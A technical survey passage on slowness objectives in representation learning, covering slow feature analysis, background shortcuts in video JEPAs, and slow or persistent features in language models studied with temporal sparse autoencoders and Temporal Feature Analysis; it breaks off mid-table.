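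More film is therefore the most direct protection against overfitting. Wiskott notes that a perfect match between a simulation and the free responses would be a clear sign of overfitting. This happened with three or four training patterns, but only weakly with 20. Berkes and Wiskott's units had 5,150 adjustable weights each and learned from 250,000 frames, so they couldn't memorise the film. A modern network has millions of weights, but 1,000 seconds of video contain only about 25,000 frames. Convolutional architectures also help because they tend to give similar outputs to similar pictures, and regularisation, such as added noise or a penalty on large weights, strengthens this tendency. None of these guarantees that a network won't overfit, so it has to be judged by its Δ-values on new recordings.

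Limited capacity may have made some outputs of small models easier to read. Wiskott compared the theory with the 2002 network, which had learned 20 random patterns sliding across a one-dimensional retina. In theory, outputs that distinguish the patterns should be slower than an output that gives only position (2.65 oscillations against 3.57 while three patterns pass). In the simulation, the position output was the slowest, at 3.89 oscillations, and the first pattern output followed at 4.86. Wiskott suspects that position was easier for the network to compute smoothly. An unlimited network would produce 19 pattern outputs slower than the position output, and because all 19 would be equally slow, they could be mixed arbitrarily.

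SFA can also miss the cause of interest without memorising anything. Konen and Koch (2009), in *How slow is slow?*, showed that it sometimes returns a signal slower than the force driving the data, such as the gradual rise and fall in the strength of a faster wave. Small changes in the settings could switch the output between the driving force and the slower signal.

### Other training signals

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) compared several training signals on the same simple videos. Each video showed three dots in separate colour channels. One moved according to known actions, one moved at random and one stayed still, in a different place in each video. The networks predicted a representation for each later frame from the first frame and the list of actions. A linear probe then read the dots' positions from these predictions.

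The table gives the probe's root-mean-square error on a square with sides of length 1. VICReg and SimCLR are slowness-like objectives here because both reward a match between the predicted and actual representations of a frame. SimCLR prevents collapse with the contrastive InfoNCE loss. Inverse dynamics trains a network to infer the action that led from one frame to the next.

| Training signal | Controlled dot | Random dot | Stationary dot |
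|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstructing the pixels | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| True positions as labels | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| None (random weights) | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

No method could predict the random dot well because its later moves were unknowable. The controlled dot was predictable, but VICReg represented it worse than an untrained network did. Sobal and colleagues conclude that VICReg and SimCLR capture only the stationary dot. That conclusion is a little too strong for SimCLR, which beat the untrained network on all three dots.

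Labels let a person choose what the network keeps. A class label such as "cup" is a slow signal in a film, since it stays the same as long as the cup is in view. But a classifier gains nothing from keeping other slow variables, such as the camera's position, unless they help to separate the classes. Like slowness, training with labels makes the outputs invariant to the cup's position, provided the training pictures show cups in many positions. Unlike SFA, it doesn't order the outputs by speed or guarantee that they are uncorrelated. Labels name only the final outputs, so the units in between may be no easier to interpret.

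Most language models learn by next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word, and the loss at each step is

−log p(next token | all earlier tokens).

The text fixes a language model's prediction target, so the model cannot reduce its error by making the target easier to predict. In a joint-embedding predictive network (JEPA), by contrast, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, as Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) point out in *Predictive Closure*. Such a network can reduce its error by producing targets that are easy to predict, such as slow variables.

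It also needs fast information. After "the keys to the cabinet", it has to know that the subject is plural in order to choose between "is" and "are", and a few words later this may no longer matter. Slow information is useful only to the extent that it improves predictions. For a slow variable s, the possible gain at each step is

I(s; next token | everything else the network knows).

Suppose that knowing a document's topic saves 0.05 bits per token. Over 2,000 tokens that comes to 100 bits, far more than the few bits saved at one verb by knowing that its subject is plural, so the topic is worth representing. Whether the document's first word has an even number of letters never changes within the document, so this variable would rank at the top under a slowness objective, but it is useless for predicting the next word.

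Work on temporal slowness supports only the modest expectation that slow causes affecting many words, such as the topic, should be recoverable from a language model somehow. These causes needn't have slow units of their own, because a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can recompute the topic from earlier tokens whenever necessary. How long its internal signals last has to be measured.

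A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it isn't restricted to a single moment as SFA is. It can produce a slow output by averaging over earlier tokens or copying the first one. A slow unit in a language model is therefore weaker evidence of a slowly changing cause than a slow SFA output is.

### What counts as a step

Slowness has a physical basis in continuous video because objects persist and cameras move smoothly, but editing breaks this continuity. At 25 frames per second, the camera's position in the earlier example has a Δ-value of about 0.0004 per frame. Cutting to an unrelated position every four seconds raises this to about 0.02, because each cut adds a large jump. Whether a variable counts as slow in edited film therefore depends mostly on how little it changes across cuts, and a channel's logo changes less than anything in the scene. Researchers can split the film at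 the cuts, but then anything that stays constant within each shot becomes perfectly slow.

The mathematics hardly changes when a network trains on distorted copies of photographs, as the original VICReg did, instead of neighbouring frames. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero note that SFA's objective is exactly the loss that pulls paired outputs together in their setting. But "slow" now means "unaffected by the distortions", and the designer chooses the distortions, much as Berkes and Wiskott chose how their window moved. If the distortions include recolouring, colour counts as fast, even though the colour of a real cup hardly changes from one second to the next.

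In text, a step is a token and has no duration. "The next morning" takes a few tokens and moves a story forward by hours, while a long description may cover a single instant. A signal that is slow in tokens persists over a long stretch of text, however much time passes in the world it describes. It persists because writers tend to stay on a subject, not because of any physical law.

A feature's Δ-value also depends on how the text is divided into steps, which is partly arbitrary. Suppose a unit-variance feature gets a new, independent value with every word. If each word is one token, its Δ-value is 2, the same as white noise. If the tokenizer splits each word into three tokens, the feature changes only at every third step and its Δ-value falls to 2/3, so it appears three times slower on the same text. Levy and colleagues similarly point out that what counts as slow for JEPA depends on the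 time step, so a network may keep a feature at one temporal resolution and omit it at another.

### Backgrounds that outlast the object

Even in continuous video, the slowest variables may not be the important ones. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Removing the Background by Adding the Background*, found that some self-supervised video models rely too heavily on the background. For example, a model can often identify swimming from the pool alone, without using any information about movement. To counter this, they blended one randomly chosen frame into all the others and trained the network to give the altered video nearly the same representation as the original.

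In *Suppressing Static Visual Cues via Normalizing Flows for Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Ma (2021) convert the frames into hidden variables. Before training, they suppress the variables that vary least over time, which are the ones SFA would keep.

In their main experiment, Sobal and colleagues isolated the problem by training networks on a million 17-frame videos of a single dot moving around a square. Each frame was 28 by 28 pixels, and the dot moved by at most 0.14 of the square's width per step. The background was either random noise or a small photograph. In one condition it changed with every frame, and in the other it stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos.

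The JEPA networks ignored the noise when the background changed, and a linear probe could recover the dot's position. They failed when the background was fixed, even though Sobal and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each type and level of noise. Networks trained to reconstruct the pixels worked with both kinds of background as long as the noise was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

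The network can satisfy the training objective by copying a few background pixels into its outputs. These pixels don't change during a video, so the prediction error is zero. They vary independently between videos, which satisfies VICReg's variance and covariance terms. The outputs then contain no information about the dot. Unlike the memorised cosine waves, this solution also works on new videos, because each of them has a fixed background. More training data therefore doesn't rule it out.

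Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *H-JEPA*. If the background varies continuously between recordings and a single frame reveals it, then for any output distribution the designer requires, some function of the background produces that distribution. Whitening, VICReg's penalties and LeJEPA's Gaussian requirement constrain only the overall distribution, so none of them can exclude a representation of the background alone. A safeguard has to depend on how the outputs change over time.

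Sobal and colleagues acknowledged using a toy dataset, but the effect also appears in real robot videos. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a representation's variance lay between recordings rather than within them. In DROID, where the room, lighting and objects change between recordings, 75% lay between recordings. In a simulation with a nearly constant scene, only 28% did. Before they added an inverse-dynamics term, planning with the DROID network worked no better than leaving the robot's arm still.

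In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same preference in the video game Pong. They trained LeWorldModel, a JEPA that predicts the effects of actions, and probed it with a fairly powerful network to test whether information was present at all. They scored the probe's error on a scale where 0 is a perfect reading and 1 is no better than guessing the average. The trained model scored 0.003 for the scoreboard and 0.999 for the ball. With random weights, the same model had scored 0.143 for the ball, so training had removed information that was there at the start. The model had 192 outputs, more than enough for the game's six variables.

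Better settings improved the ball's score to 0.163, but tuning helped much less in two more complex games. In one of them, the error for a jumping dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in training and then rose back to 1, a change that was not visible in the training loss. Good scores can also be misleading. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports that probes for position do well whether or not an object's velocity can be recovered.

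### Remedies and a partial rebuttal

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, reproduced the moving-dot result and found the same failure in film of a real pendulum with added noise. The standard contrastive loss compares a frame with frames from other recordings, which a network can tell apart by the background alone. Gulati and Nemenman instead compared each frame with others from the same recording, where a fixed background doesn't help to distinguish them. Probe errors for the dot and the pendulum then stayed close to those of networks trained with labels. Longer recordings improved these results but not those from the standard loss.

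The method still works poorly when the noise lasts about as long as the recording, and it requires each recording to cover a wide range of the system's behaviour. It also does not reward the network for encoding anything constant within a recording, which could include the identity of the only object in view.

Inverse dynamics loses different information. In the three-dot videos, it kept the controlled dot but lost the stationary one, and *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) reports that it misses things that matter to an agent but are not reflected in its actions. Karmann and colleagues instead train the network to predict a representation of the difference between successive frames, which needs no action labels. In four simulated tasks with a fixed wood-grain background, their planner succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for LeWorldModel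 and 77.2% with inverse dynamics. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) places two states close together if they lead to similar behaviour, whatever the background looks like.

All of these remedies weaken the preference for slow outputs or add something to balance it, which counts against the idea that the slowest variables in a video are usually the ones worth learning. They don't show whether single units are interpretable, because nearly all the evidence comes from probes of whole representations.

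Levy and colleagues argue that slowness is only part of what JEPA selects for. In their account, an ideally trained network keeps the set of features S that maximises

I(S now; S at the next step)

within the capacity available. A traffic light that changes at random is hard to predict, but its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop, so a network that represents the cyclist may keep the light too. In their experiments on simple image sequences, an unpredictable feature did become easier to decode as it became more useful for predicting others. When features evolve independently, this account agrees with the earlier ones, and a fixed background still wins.

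Slow variables are sometimes the right ones to keep. H-JEPA stacks several predictive networks, each predicting further ahead than the one below. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the higher levels lost the pose of the legs but kept the robot's position, which is what a route planner needs. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73%. This separation appeared only where the fastest variables changed much faster than the slowest. In the object-moving tasks, they changed less than twice as fast, and the higher levels discarded little.

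## Slow and fast signals inside language models

Ordinary training doesn't reward a language model for changing slowly, but slow signals that help prediction, such as a text's topic, may arise anyway.

### What one reading contains

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The list at a given token and layer is called the hidden state. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each hidden state has 2,304 numbers. Each layer can also copy information from the states at earlier tokens into the current one, through a mechanism called attention. The state at a comma in a paragraph about rivers can therefore contain information about rivers.

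A reading taken at one token can therefore reflect earlier text. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents of 48 sentences that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They used a linear probe to predict, from a model's state at the end of a sentence, whether the last switch had come zero, one or two sentences earlier. Chance accuracy was 33%. Across ten models, the probe's accuracy was 84% to 96% for language and 40% to 53% for topic. The current sentence alone doesn't contain the answer, so the models must have carried it forward from earlier ones. They had also removed each document's average state and any smooth trend with position, so the probe could hardly have relied on those.

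### How much of a state comes from its context

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how hidden states change along a text, mainly in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first estimated how many directions the states use. At a fixed position, they took the states from M different texts, computed the cosine c between every pair and inverted the average of its square:

dimension = 1 / ⟨c²⟩

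If the states spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, the average squared cosine is 1/50 and the estimate is 50. The estimate rose steadily with position but stayed nearly flat when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text.

They interpret the rise as a growing number of concepts, since a later token has more context to represent. But a shared component that fades with position would also make the estimate rise, because the formula doesn't subtract the average state. For example, if one direction common to all texts accounts for half of each state's squared length, the estimate can't exceed 4, however varied the rest is.

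They also measured the similarity between a state and the states 5 to 20 tokens before it. This similarity varied with position in the text, so no single set of correlations describes the whole sequence. SFA averages over all times, which would blur these differences.

In a third measurement, Lubana and colleagues projected each state onto the space spanned by up to 100 preceding states and found that this space contained up to about 80% of the variance. A hundred random directions would capture only about 4% if states were spread evenly over Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Real states are not spread evenly, however, and the more they concentrate in a few directions, the more variance any hundred states will explain.

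The projection behind the 80% also uses the current state to choose the best weights for the earlier ones, so the figure measures how much of the current state they can express, not how well they predict it. When Lubana and colleagues trained a module to rebuild Gemma's states as blends of earlier ones, it explained 29% of the variance on stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text.

The predictable share also seems to depend on depth. Temporal Feature Analysis, a new method from Lubana and colleagues, splits each state into a part predictable from context and a part that is new. The predictable part made up 74% to 80% of the reconstructed signal's size in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, but only about 40% in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context that is no longer needed as they select the next word.

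### Splitting a state by frequency

A more direct way to look for slowness is to treat each unit's activations along a text as a signal and separate its low frequencies from its high ones. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) did this in *Language Through a Prism* with BERT, an earlier language model that reads text in both directions. Removing a band of frequencies removes information about variation at the corresponding scale, such as words, sentences or whole documents. They also built a "prism layer", which assigns different units to different bands during training. This made the model more sensitive to long-range relations between tokens, and its representations did about as well as BERT's or better on tasks at several scales.

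A low-pass filter always returns something slow, even from noise, so its output should be judged by how much of the signal it keeps. For short stories of up to 100 tokens, Lubana and colleagues found about half of the signal in the lowest tenth of the frequency range, which covers cycles of 20 tokens or longer. White noise would have only about a tenth of its energy there. The slow share includes the constant part of the signal, some of which may be the same for every text.

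### How long a feature lasts

These figures describe whole states and can't show which features last. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured features one at a time. They trained standard sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features of which about 20 are active at each token. Every feature has its own direction in the hidden state. Write p(t) for how far the state at token t extends in that direction. The persistence after τ tokens is

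R(τ) = (⟨p(t + τ)⟩ₐ − ⟨p⟩) / (⟨p(t)⟩ₐ − ⟨p⟩),

where ⟨ ⟩ₐ is an average over the tokens t at which the feature is active and ⟨p⟩ is the average over all tokens. Suppose p averages 1 overall, 9 when the feature is active and 3 twenty tokens later. Then R(20) = 2/8 = 0.25, so a quarter of the rise is left.

Luo and colleagues compared natural documents with a control in which neighbouring sentences always came from different documents. In natural documents, the median R was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. In the control, it fell to roughly zero well before that. Fitting a power law, R ∝ τ^(−β), to both curves gave a β of about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. Each doubling of the distance thus leaves about 80% of the signal in a natural document but only about 54% in the control. Structure within sentences can't explain the difference,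 because both kinds of text contain intact sentences.

A persistent feature in this sense needn't be slow. For example, a feature might be active at a random fifth of the tokens in football reports and never in other texts, which make up nearly all of the data. Its R would stay near 0.2 for an entire report, but its Δ-value would be about 1.6, close to the value of 2 for white noise, because it keeps switching on and off. R measures whether a feature tends to come back, which may happen simply because the text mentions the subject again.

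Other results from the same study suggest that features often return rather than stay on. Luo and colleagues tested whether a feature's past activity helps correct the error that an autoencoder leaves at a later token. Past activity removed only 0.4% to 0.9% of the error one token later, and less at greater distances. Activity from unrelated documents removed none, so the effect is real but small. In this test, between 9% and 24% of features showed no sign of carrying their activity forward to the next token.

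Luo and colleagues also introduced Persistent SAEs, autoencoders that learn a coefficient λ for each feature, the share of its value carried over from one token to the next. In Pythia-160M the median λ was 0.125, and 95% of features had a λ below 0.445, so most lose more than half of their carried value in a single token. A few features were much slower, such as a cosmology feature in Gemma-2-2B with a λ of 0.918, which halves the carried value in about eight tokens. R stays above zero for much longer, over hundreds of tokens, probably because the language model keeps bringing the context back through attention, which reactivates the feature.

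Larger models had more persistent features. Across ten models, the median λ rose almost steadily with size. In the Pythia family, it rose from 0.125 at 160 million parameters to 0.338 at 12 billion. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity for long-range context, but have not tested this. Zhang and Marin-Llobet found no steady trend with size in how clearly five Qwen3 models represented their timers, so the two studies don't suggest a general rule.

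An older experiment isolates memory better than R does. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien and colleagues (2020) studied LSTMs, recurrent networks common before transformers. They compared each unit's activity on the same passage after different preceding texts, so any difference must come from the earlier text. In a word-level network, about 70% of the 635 units they mapped lost this difference within three words. Two units already known to track whether a subject is singular or plural had timescales of about three words, and a unit that tracks syntax had one of about seven. In a character-level network, the slowest unit took 50 characters to lose half of the difference.

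Both studies found many fast units or features and a small slow group, although the networks and measurements differ. An LSTM has to store whatever it will need later, while a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so a short timescale is weaker evidence of forgetting in a transformer than in an LSTM.

### Straighter, but not necessarily slower

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023) reported that as a language model reads a sentence, its states follow a straighter path in deeper layers than in earlier ones, as Hénaff and colleagues had proposed for vision. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), Hosseini, Li and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 models these paths also straighten as the context grows. This happened in natural text and in descriptions of walks across a grid, where it accompanied better predictions, but not in every kind of task.

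The straightening may be quite local. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) links people's reading effort to the direction of a model's path over about three words, and suggests that people may plan about that far ahead when they write. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that straightening is concentrated at the last word of a sentence and that the largest jump between successive states comes just after it.

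Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, give a useful figure for the last layer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to turn descriptions into search patterns, and measured

1 − cos(hₜ − hᵣ, hᵣ − hₛ)

for the hidden states h at three tokens in order, s, r and t. A straight path scores 0. Ordinary fine-tuning gave about 1.4, which they compare to Brownian motion. A random walk in many dimensions would score about 1, however, because its steps are unrelated. States drawn independently at every token would score 1.5, since each step away from a random point tends to lead back towards the centre. By this measure, the last layer looks more like fresh noise than like a wandering path.

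The last layer may still hold slow signals. If every state also contains the same large vector for the document's topic, that vector cancels when we subtract one state from another, and the score is still 1.5. Straightness is therefore a poor test for signals that stay constant throughout a text, which are the slowest of all.

Huang and colleagues then added this measure to the training loss. With a sixteenth of the data, their model performed as well as one fine-tuned the ordinary way on the full dataset. The added term rewards straight paths rather than slow ones, and they did not test whether it made single units easier to interpret.

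### Topics or leftovers

A slow signal may represent a topic or a task, but it may also represent something incidental, such as the position in the text or the style of the document. Luo and colleagues' comparison can't separate topic from style. Their documents came from the Pile, which draws on 22 sources, including academic papers, books, code and online discussions, so sentences from different documents differ in format and tone as well as in subject. A feature for mathematical markup would persist in a natural document and fade in the mixed-sentence control, just as a feature for cosmology would. Mixing sentences only from documents of the same type would be a better test.

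The slow features that Luo and colleagues list mostly correspond to subjects, such as weather, cancer research, fast cars and ethnic conflict. Their fast features include fixed strings, such as a JavaScript function call. These examples support the topic interpretation, but Luo and colleagues selected them, and all had high automated interpretability scores.

Even a slow signal that is easy to name may have little influence on what the model does. Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted hidden states in the direction that represents the time since the last language switch. Full shifts changed a probe's reading of that time to the intended value in 94% of cases. They checked the effect on output in only one case, where they changed the time from one sentence to two, and found no consistent effect on whether the models favoured English or German next. The models' preferences did depend on the pattern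 of switches, so the models used some timing information, but apparently not in the form the probe had found.

### Language models trained to be slow

Researchers have trained some small language models with an explicit slowness term. In *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs*, Merity, McCann and Socher (2017) penalised the distance between an LSTM's successive outputs, an idea they traced to Hinton and Földiák. In a model with 13 million parameters, the penalty lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 78.4 to 74.1. Penalising large activations instead lowered it to 73.0, so slowness had no special advantage. Merity and colleagues did not examine what the units represented.

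In *Contextually Guided Transformers via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhmoginov, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether slowness makes a language model easier to interpret. They gave small transformers a separate context vector that adjusts the later layers. They had expected the vector to change gradually, but after ordinary training it jumped from token to token. Even when they trained the model to work with the vector frozen partway through a text, the vector usually still varied with position and contained irrelevant information.

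They then added two terms to the loss. One penalises changes in the vector's direction between successive tokens, and the other pushes the vectors of different texts towards right angles, which prevents collapse. In one test, the model saw worked examples of an arithmetic rule with two hidden multipliers and had to apply the rule to new numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct with the vector frozen | Change between tokens | Error in reading the multipliers |
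|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 15.3% | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Also with a frozen vector | 77.5% | 77.0% | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Also with the two added terms | 78.6% | 77.5% | 0.07 | 0.04 |

For the frozen test, the researchers fixed the vector after two examples and then removed those examples from the text. Training for this test alone halved the vector's variation, because it favored a vector that remained useful later and therefore changed less. The two added terms made the vector much slower still and made the multipliers easier to recover with a linear fit, with almost no loss of accuracy.

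With ordinary text, the vector came to represent topics. When Zhmoginov and colleagues joined unrelated excerpts, it changed within about 10 to 20 tokens of each join. Wikipedia pages from eight categories formed separate clusters, except that mathematical identities overlapped with theoretical physics. These clusters generally did not appear without the added terms. The anti-collapse term may partly explain the clusters, since it directly rewards distinguishing between texts.

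This is good evidence that a slowness objective can help turn a mixed context signal into a readable one, at least in a small model. No one seems to have published a comparable test on a large language model. The evidence also concerns the vector as a whole. As in the square room, rotating the vector's coordinates would leave the added terms, the linear fits and the cluster plots unchanged, so these can't show whether any single unit stands for a topic.

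## Sparse autoencoders built to find slow features

Adding a slowness term to the training of a large language model would be expensive, and most people who interpret such models work with ones that are already trained. They can instead train a second, smaller network on the model's hidden states. This is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Sparsity also limits the arbitrary rotations that are a problem for slowness objectives, because mixing two sparse features usually gives two features that are active more often. Since 2025, several groups have changed the SAE to take account of time.

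### The standard sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For a hidden state x, they compute

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f lists the activations of all the features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. The usual training loss, as given in *Latent Terms* (2026), is

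‖x − x̂‖² + μ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the activations multiplied by a constant μ, so a feature stays off unless activating it reduces the error by more than it increases the second term.

Most SAEs in this section enforce sparsity with BatchTopK instead. To average 20 active features per token in a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the 20 × B largest activations across the batch and sets the rest to zero. Some tokens therefore have more than 20 active features.

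Time plays no part in this loss, and shuffling the training tokens wouldn't change its total. Lubana and colleagues put the point in terms of probability. Minimising the loss amounts to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent:

P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−μ‖f₁‖₁) × … × exp(−μ‖f_T‖₁)

They also prove that features can flicker when an SAE may activate only a few at a time. If the hidden states vary in at least as many independent directions as the number of features the SAE may activate at once, some nearly identical states must activate different sets of features. Dokme and Vishwanath saw this kind of flickering in SAEs trained on video models.

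But an SAE can find slow features without a term for time in its loss. If the hidden state at every token contains the topic, an encoder that reads one token at a time can pick it out, much as SFA computes the camera's position from a single frame. However, the loss doesn't favor such a feature over a detector for a common word. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs mostly find such detectors. In one public SAE, they list more than 50 features that respond to the word "the".

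### Temporal SAEs: pulling neighbouring tokens together

Bhalla and colleagues assume that meaning changes slowly through a text while grammar changes from word to word. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, and a feature for plural nouns should be active only at words such as "plants".

Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of the dictionary for "high-level" features. Two reconstruction terms separate these from the "low-level" rest:

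‖x − W_H f_H − b‖² + ‖x − W f − b‖²

In the first term, the high-level features f_H reconstruct the hidden state alone, using their own directions W_H. In the second, all the features reconstruct it together, so the low-level features learn what the high-level features leave out. This arrangement comes from the earlier Matryoshka SAE, which is a useful baseline because it has the same two groups but no temporal term.

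The new part is a contrastive loss on the high-level features alone. Write zᵢ for their activations at a token in pair i, z′ᵢ for their activations at the token just before it, and s for the cosine similarity. Half of the loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(zᵢ, z′ⱼ))]

and the other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. This is the InfoNCE loss from video training, without the constant τ that adjusts its sharpness.

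Without τ, the loss only weakly distinguishes good features from constant ones. SAE activations are never negative, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 pairs in a batch, each half of the loss would be 6.9 for constant features, and the best possible features would lower it only to 5.9. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the standard formula may not suit sparse features and sketch a linear alternative.

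Collapse isn't much of a danger here, since the high-level features must also reconstruct the hidden state. A bigger concern is that the pairs in a batch mostly come from different texts, so encoding any property that neighbouring tokens share and other texts lack will lower the loss. Such properties include the document's topic, but also its language, format and tone. In video, encoding a fixed background lowers a contrastive loss in the same way.

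Of the four designs in this section, the Temporal SAE is the closest to SFA. Its encoder reads one hidden state at a time and has no memory, so it can't produce a slow feature by averaging its own past activations. The language model's attention may already have done some averaging, and no SAE can undo that. The training loss favours slow features, and the researchers set their number in advance, but the encoder must still extract them from a single hidden state.

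#### What the high-level features contain

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features and a budget of 20. They trained probes on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The probes used between 1 and 20 features to predict a token's subject area, the question it came from or its part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech.

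The result for subjects is more informative than the result for questions. The contrastive loss already rewards telling one text from another, which is close to identifying the question. Each subject area includes many different questions, and the training used no subject labels.

The other main results are below. "Smoothness" is a measure of jumps, so lower is smoother. For each feature that is active at least once in a text, it takes the largest value of

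|f(t) − f(t−1)| / ‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖

and averages these values over features and texts. For the automated interpretability score, the language model Llama-3.3-70B wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which examples would activate the feature.

| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
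| Pythia-160M, Temporal | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 (all features) | – | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Temporal | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 (all features) | – | 0.83 |

Over the whole dictionary, Temporal SAEs were about as smooth as the others (0.12 on Pythia and 0.13 on Gemma). The contrastive loss seems to have sorted features into a smoother and a rougher group more than it made them smoother overall. How well it sorted them depends on the measure. On Gemma, the gap between the Temporal SAE's two groups was much wider than the Matryoshka SAE's by a wavelet measure, but only slightly wider by a comparison of power at high and low frequencies (0.75 and 0.91 for the Temporal SAE, 0.77 and 0.89 for the Matryoshka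 SAE).

The features did not become easier to describe. Their interpretability scores are the same on Gemma and slightly lower on Pythia, but the Pythia difference is small compared with the standard deviation across features, which is about 0.16.

#### Steering

Bhalla and colleagues tested the causal sense of interpretability with a steering experiment. They raised the activation of each of 30 features in Gemma-2-2B and asked Llama-3.3-70B to grade whether the resulting text showed the feature's concept and stayed coherent. Temporal SAE features gave a better trade-off between showing the concept and staying coherent than features from two Matryoshka SAEs. For example, a feature for medical case reports produced plausible case reports at low, medium and high strengths. The matching Matryoshka feature produced text about quantum physics at the lowest strength and a string of repeated digits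 at the highest.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that steering raises a feature's activation throughout a passage, which suits features trained to stay on. The choice of features may also have helped the Temporal SAE. Judging by their index numbers, at least 14 of the Matryoshka features came from the larger group, which holds more specific features, compared with 7 of the Temporal SAE's. Broad features might steer better whether or not they were trained for slowness.

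#### Is plain slowness enough?

Bhalla and colleagues tested what the contrast with other texts contributes by replacing it with the classic slowness term, a plain penalty on change, α‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖². On Pythia, probes using five features then did worse on subject (by 0.07) and question (by 0.10), while reconstruction improved slightly.

The plain slowness penalty probably had the wrong weight. It is meant to reduce jumps in the features, but with it the high-level features' smoothness score (higher is rougher) rose by 0.07, to about 0.16. That is rougher than the Matryoshka SAE, which has no temporal term. A fairer test would try several weights before concluding that plain slowness doesn't work.

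Which features count as slow also depends on how far apart the paired tokens are, as it does for pairs of video frames. When the researchers paired each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens earlier, probes got better at identifying the question (by 0.11) and worse at identifying part of speech (by 0.10), with little change on subject.

Bhalla and colleagues used a Temporal SAE to compare the features of replies that human raters had chosen or rejected in a dataset of AI conversations. Some differences made sense, such as "crime and malicious activities". Others, such as "legal and formal language", tracked reply length, since rejected replies averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38. The SAE thus helped uncover a bias in the data, although the feature's name doesn't suggest length. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), other researchers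 used Temporal SAEs to study how training for reasoning changes a model.

### Temporal Feature Analysis: what the context predicts

In Lubana and colleagues' Temporal Feature Analysis, each hidden state is the sum of a predictable part and a new part:

x(t) = D z_p(t) + D z_n(t)

Both parts use the same dictionary of directions, D. An attention layer computes the predictable code z_p by blending information from earlier tokens. An ordinary SAE encoder then handles the remainder:

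z_n = σ(Dᵀ(x − D z_p))

The loss is

‖x − D(z_p + z_n)‖² + μR(z_n)

where R is a sparsity penalty. It applies only to the new part, so the predictable part can use as many dictionary entries as it likes.

No term in this loss rewards slowness, and a predictable signal needn't be slow. But the attention layer forms a weighted average of earlier tokens, with positive weights that add up to one, and such averages tend to change slowly whatever their inputs. SFA restricts its functions to input from a single moment in order to exclude such averaging. The attention layer's weights also depend on the current hidden state, so a code that is "predictable" in this sense can't necessarily be predicted before the token arrives.

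To measure slowness, Lubana and colleagues split the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B into slow and fast parts at the frequency that divided their energy equally. They then compared each part with the codes using CKA, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the similarities between tokens in one representation match those in another.

| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
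|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
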